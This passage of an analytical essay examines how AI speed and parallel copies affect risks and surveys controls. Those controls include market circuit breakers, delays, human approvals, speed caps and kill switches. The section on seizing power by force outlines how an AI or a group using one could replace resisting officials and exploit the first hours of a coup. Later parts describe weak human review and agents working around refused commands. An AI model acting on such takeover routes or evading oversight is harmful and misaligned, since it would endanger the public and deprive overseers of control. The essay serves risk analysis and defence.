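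The adviser's knowledge therefore matters more than its thinking speed. Good advice could reduce the number of failed attempts, which would save laboratory time that speed alone can't. More copies could also give the same advice to many groups at once. Each group would still have to do its own practical work, but with more groups trying, one would be more likely to succeed.

Defences against disease have similar delays. In January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US government designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence. US emergency authorisation came only that December, after clinical trials in thousands of volunteers. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only about 1% of the time. The risk remains very serious because deaths are irreversible, but thinking speed has little effect on it.

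### Seizing power by force

To hold a country, an AI system or a group of people using one would have to control things in the physical world. If it had to make its own robots and weapons, it would need mines, factories and power plants, which take months or years to build. Faster thinking might improve the designs, but it would not speed up physical processes such as the setting of concrete.

A plan that used existing machines and institutions would involve less waiting. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running. In August 1991, an attempted coup in the Soviet Union collapsed within three days, partly because some units would not act against the crowds. Large numbers of AI copies could reduce this dependence. If 100,000 officials refused to work for a new regime, it would need something like 100,000 copies to replace them,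 because a few very fast copies could not attend as many meetings at once.

Speed would matter most in the first hours of a coup. A group whose AI could read every intercepted message and revise the group's plans within seconds would have a large advantage over ministers still trying to reach one another by phone. A group with a slower model might miss that chance, and the opposition might organise before it got another.

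Fast AI research could also add to the risk indirectly by giving one group much better technology before others knew it existed. The group would still have to manufacture any new weapons, but it could install new software immediately on machines already running.

### Speed and numbers compared

The ratings below are rough judgements that assume the AI is capable enough to carry out its part of each plan. Cyberattack has two rows because looking for unknown flaws and exploiting a known one benefit differently from speed and from running more copies.

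| Risk | How much is computation | Slowest part of the defence | Can people undo the harm? | Effect of more speed | Effect of more copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw | Most of it | People installing fixes | Damaged files often, stolen secrets no | Large | Moderate |
| Searching for unknown flaws | Nearly all of it | People checking and fixing what AI finds | Yes, if defenders fix the flaw before anyone uses it | Moderate | Large |
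| Automated AI research | Most of it, but experiments take time | Decisions by companies and governments | Partly, until a model or method spreads | Large, until experiments set the pace | Moderate |
| Military escalation | Much of it in computer attacks and jamming, little in moving forces | Political leaders | No | Large | Small for loss of control, large for fighting strength |
| Persuasion | Little, because people have to read and reply | Journalists and public debate | Often, but not a completed vote or payment | Small | Large |
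| Biological weapons | Little, because laboratory work dominates | Testing and making vaccines | No | Small | Moderate |
| Seizing power by force | Little if it needs factories, more if it uses existing systems | Officials and soldiers organising resistance | Rarely | Moderate, mainly in the first hours | Large |

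## Ways to give people time back

Stock exchanges have been slowing down fast machines for decades, so they provide the best evidence on whether it works.

### Trading halts and delays

The United States adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. According to National Law Review's *Trading halts and other trading restrictions*, share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the trading day is nearly over. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Fifteen minutes gives people time to read the news and reconsider their orders, which the five-second pause in the flash crash did not.

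There have been few halts to study. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020) notes that before 2020 the breakers had stopped trading only once, in 1997. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) covers four more, all in March 2020. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after those halts, but investors also bought more of the worst-hit shares. It concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market. The World Federation of Exchanges agrees in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, though it represents the companies that run the halts.

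A halt can also speed up the fall that triggers it, if investors rush to sell before trading stops. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that prices in March 2020 did fall faster as they neared the 7% threshold. On three of the four days, however, the market then stayed near 7% down for most of the day. On the other day it stayed there until noon and later fell almost twice as far. Nobody can know what would have happened without the halts.

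A separate rule, limit up-limit down, keeps the price of each share within a band. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, explain that regulators intended it to replace circuit breakers for single shares. The older breakers paused trading after a price had moved too far, while the band blocks trades at extreme prices, which should leave exchanges with fewer trades to cancel.

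The exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which lets it update its own prices before the fastest traders can exploit out-of-date ones. IEX introduced shares in alphabetical order when it became a full exchange, and *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2018) used this to compare shares that had the delay with shares that didn't yet. Trading costs fell on average. Delays that apply only to some orders can instead favour the fastest traders.

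The IEX delay helps by making a tiny lead in speed worthless. It lasts only 350 microseconds, which is far too short for people to think. Even OpenAI's Ultrafast service writes only a quarter of a token in that time. The same idea could work for AI agents with a much longer delay. If a payment service processed agents' orders once a minute in a random sequence, an agent that decided in one second would usually gain nothing over one that took 20 seconds. The faster agent's owner would then have less reason to skip a safety check to save time.

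### What would trigger a stop for AI agents

A market halt depends on one public number, but a stop for AI agents would need a different trigger. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests several for a marketplace of agents, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a jump in the number of new tools agents create. The response could range from slowing down particular agents to pausing all nonessential activity. Because these triggers measure unusual activity rather than harm, they might cause a halt on a busy shopping day and miss a theft that didn't disrupt normal patterns.

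People who wait until the harm is measurable can act too late. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. Their owner would tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. When a price alert made many agents buy at once, every order was within its own limit, but the total reached 2.4 times what the owner would tolerate, and 48 times with 1,000 agents.

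Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker that halted all the agents once losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker had instant data, but at 2.2 times when the data arrived 50 time steps late, which was as long as the buying rush lasted. The same delay does more damage when agents act faster, because agents that act ten times as often place ten times as many orders before the data arrives.

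Mohammadi's alternative uses software that the agents can't alter to check each order in advance, much as the price band does for shares. The software estimates how much of the money would be unrecoverable, adds it to a running total and blocks any order that would take the total over the limit. This kept losses at about half the limit, however many agents there were. But it let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, which would be costly if buying was the right decision. It also needs good estimates, which are hard to make for losses such as a leaked secret.

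Stopping an agent must also be safe. In the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a rule that made AI trading agents sell after a 3% loss turned 400 of 450 shocks into a price collapse of more than half, because each wave of selling pushed more agents past their own loss limits. The paper recommends halting the agent without selling what it holds, and having a simple, separate program do this because one of the AI systems took over four minutes to decide. This approach causes a few false halts per hour in calm markets. For other kinds of agent, even halting can do damage, for example if the agent is halfway through moving a database.

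Financial regulators are considering stops of this kind. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech for the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

Existing legal powers to stop AI systems work far more slowly. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists these powers, and several of the ones in the EU's AI Act only control whether a company may offer a system on the market. A California law gives an AI provider 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-made content. An AI running at 89 times human speed could fit four working years into that time.

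### Waiting periods and approvals

A waiting period delays an action after the agent has decided on it, so somebody can still cancel it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such delays, among other controls, for the Australian government. An email service could keep deleted messages for a month, for example, or a bank could hold a large payment overnight. The delay makes an irreversible action reversible for a while, but it also holds up legitimate actions and achieves nothing if nobody looks at what is waiting.

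An approval rule is stricter, because the action doesn't happen until a person agrees to it. Suppose an AI does h hours of human-equivalent work between approvals, runs at a speed multiple of s, and waits a hours for each approval. If it can't make progress while it waits, then

effective speed multiple = h / (h/s + a)

The table gives the result when each approval takes 15 minutes.

| Human-equivalent work between approvals | AI at 89 times human speed | AI at 1,000 times human speed |
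|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 8 hours | 24 | 31 |
| 40 hours | 57 | 138 |

However fast the AI runs, its effective multiple can't exceed h / a. With an approval for every hour of work, making the AI 11 times faster therefore barely raises that multiple. Approvals for every 40 hours of work slow the AI much less, but they also give people less protection. An AI running at 89 times human speed would keep almost two-thirds of its advantage. If each of those approvals took a full day, the effective multiple would fall to 1.6. A developer could reasonably accept that for irreversible actions if they are rare.

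### People who approve by habit

Approvals give people time to think, but people don't always use it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high rate is not alarming in itself. But Anthropic also had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to use the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

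The testers had nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But other research has also found problems with human review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effects clear.

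Setting rules in advance may not prevent this fatigue. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested the idea on 113 people with no professional software background, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who wrote standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less of this overreach than people who judged every action separately. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

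People may do better when an agent asks less often and about larger questions. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Some of the plan rejections probably reflect taste rather than caution, but they show that people read the plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends making it clearer whether an action is reversible. It also recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent refused one command can try another that does the same thing.

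### Caps on serial speed

A cap on tokens per second would limit thinking speed directly. In *How to not build AGI*, part of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre lists a "speed limit" among the controls that manufacturers could build into AI chips. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, would set the limit. One way to enforce it would be to let each chip connect only to others on an approved list, which limits how many can share the work of running a model. Aguirre also proposes licensing a fixed amount of computing at a time, so that a model stops unless the governor keeps renewing its licence.

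The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) describes similar licences and expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but reports that several technical problems remain. In Ma and Forzani's simulations (*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, 2026), small changes to a chip's memory system slowed token generation by up to 80%.

However, Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^20 operations per second would not limit the speed of a single copy. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define this speed roughly as that of the whole cluster running the model. If a large model needs 10^12 operations per token, one copy running at 750 tokens per second uses less than 10^15 operations per second, so the cap is more than 100,000 times higher. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a more recent proposal, also limits total computing for AI research rather than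 the speed of each copy.

A speed cap would be hard to verify. Anyone can time a public service, but outsiders can't time the copies that a company runs internally, and counting the company's chips wouldn't reveal how fast each copy runs. Licensing only specialised fast hardware might be easier, since that hardware is expensive and few companies make it. But *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that current tracking compares chips by the speed of their separate memory, which the designs from Groq and Cerebras don't rely on. So the comparison misses what makes some of the fastest chips fast. A developer could also comply with a cap on tokens per second and still finish tasks sooner by training its model to use fewer tokens.

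A developer under a cap could use the freed chips to run more copies. Suppose the cap cut each copy from 750 tokens per second to 50. By Steinhardt's rule, about 58 slow copies could run on the chips that one fast copy had used. If each step of a job depended on the one before, the extra copies would not help, and the job would take 15 times as long. If the parallelization exponent λ is 0.4, the job would run at about a third of its former speed. If λ is 0.75, it would run 1.4 times as fast, so a sensible developer would already have chosen slow copies without the cap.

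A speed cap would therefore mostly affect work where speed leaves people the least time to respond. It would do little about mass persuasion or the search for unknown software flaws, where the number of AIs running matters more than their speed. It would also slow law-abiding defenders while an attacker with unlicensed hardware kept running at full speed.

### Defenders that run equally fast

Companies can speed up their defences instead of slowing down attackers. In announcing Ultrafast alongside OpenAI, Er recommends it to companies looking for the cause of an outage and to security teams responding to a cyberattack. Cerebras has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells the hardware, but the argument is sound, since finding out what an intruder has done is a chain of dependent steps, and speed helps with that as much as it helps the intruder. Breeden likewise wants financial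 firms to install security fixes quickly, but haste has risks. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many firms at once.

The advantage can disappear if a person has to approve the response. Suppose an attacking AI needs 40 hours of human-equivalent thought to finish its attack, and a defending AI needs four hours to work out how to block it. The table gives the clock times if both run at the same speed.

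| Speed of both AIs | Attack finishes | Defence finishes without approval | Defence finishes with a 30-minute approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 4 hours | 24 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 89 times human speed | 27 minutes | 3 minutes | 33 minutes |

At ten times human speed, there is plenty of time to ask a person, but at 89 times, the defence succeeds only if nobody has to approve it. A defence that matches the attacker's speed can therefore protect the computers while leaving people out of the decision.

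Anthropic's automated check has already replaced people in this way for many routine decisions. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the check blocks three actions in a row, the software goes back to asking the user, who may be approving by habit. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

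*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests giving some automated overseers the power to interrupt agents at superhuman speed, along with a safe way to resume if the interruption was a mistake. Developers could let an automated defender pause an agent or disconnect a computer immediately, but require a person to approve anything permanent. This would give people time to think while the agent is stopped. It works less well where stopping is dangerous, as in a hospital or a power grid. An attacker might also trigger pauses deliberately.

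### Rules that require human involvement

Governments have begun to promise that people will stay involved in the most dangerous decisions. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that Presidents Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen in November, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work.

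"Involved" could mean that an officer approves every target, or that an officer switched the system on that morning. Even requiring approval for every target might not help much. The Patriot operators who shot down the British Tornado themselves decided to fire, but they couldn't check the system's output. A useful rule would have to specify how long the person has, what they can check independently and what happens if they don't answer. Each country would also struggle to verify the other's compliance, because a missile looks the same whether or not a person approved its launch.

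Competition works against all rules of this kind. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that safety checks can make agents slower and more expensive, putting them at a disadvantage against agents without such checks. That pressure is already visible in software. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automated check complete about 25% more code changes, although keen adopters may have been more productive anyway. By its count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about running commands. Breeden thinks that having a person in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

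A rule is easier to keep when it binds all competitors at once. A market-wide halt stops every trader, so nobody loses business to a rival by obeying it. Many competing firms depend on the same payment networks, cloud companies and chip makers, which could similarly impose delays on AI agents. Two opposing armies have no shared supplier that could impose a delay on both, so each would have to trust that the other was also waiting for a person to decide.
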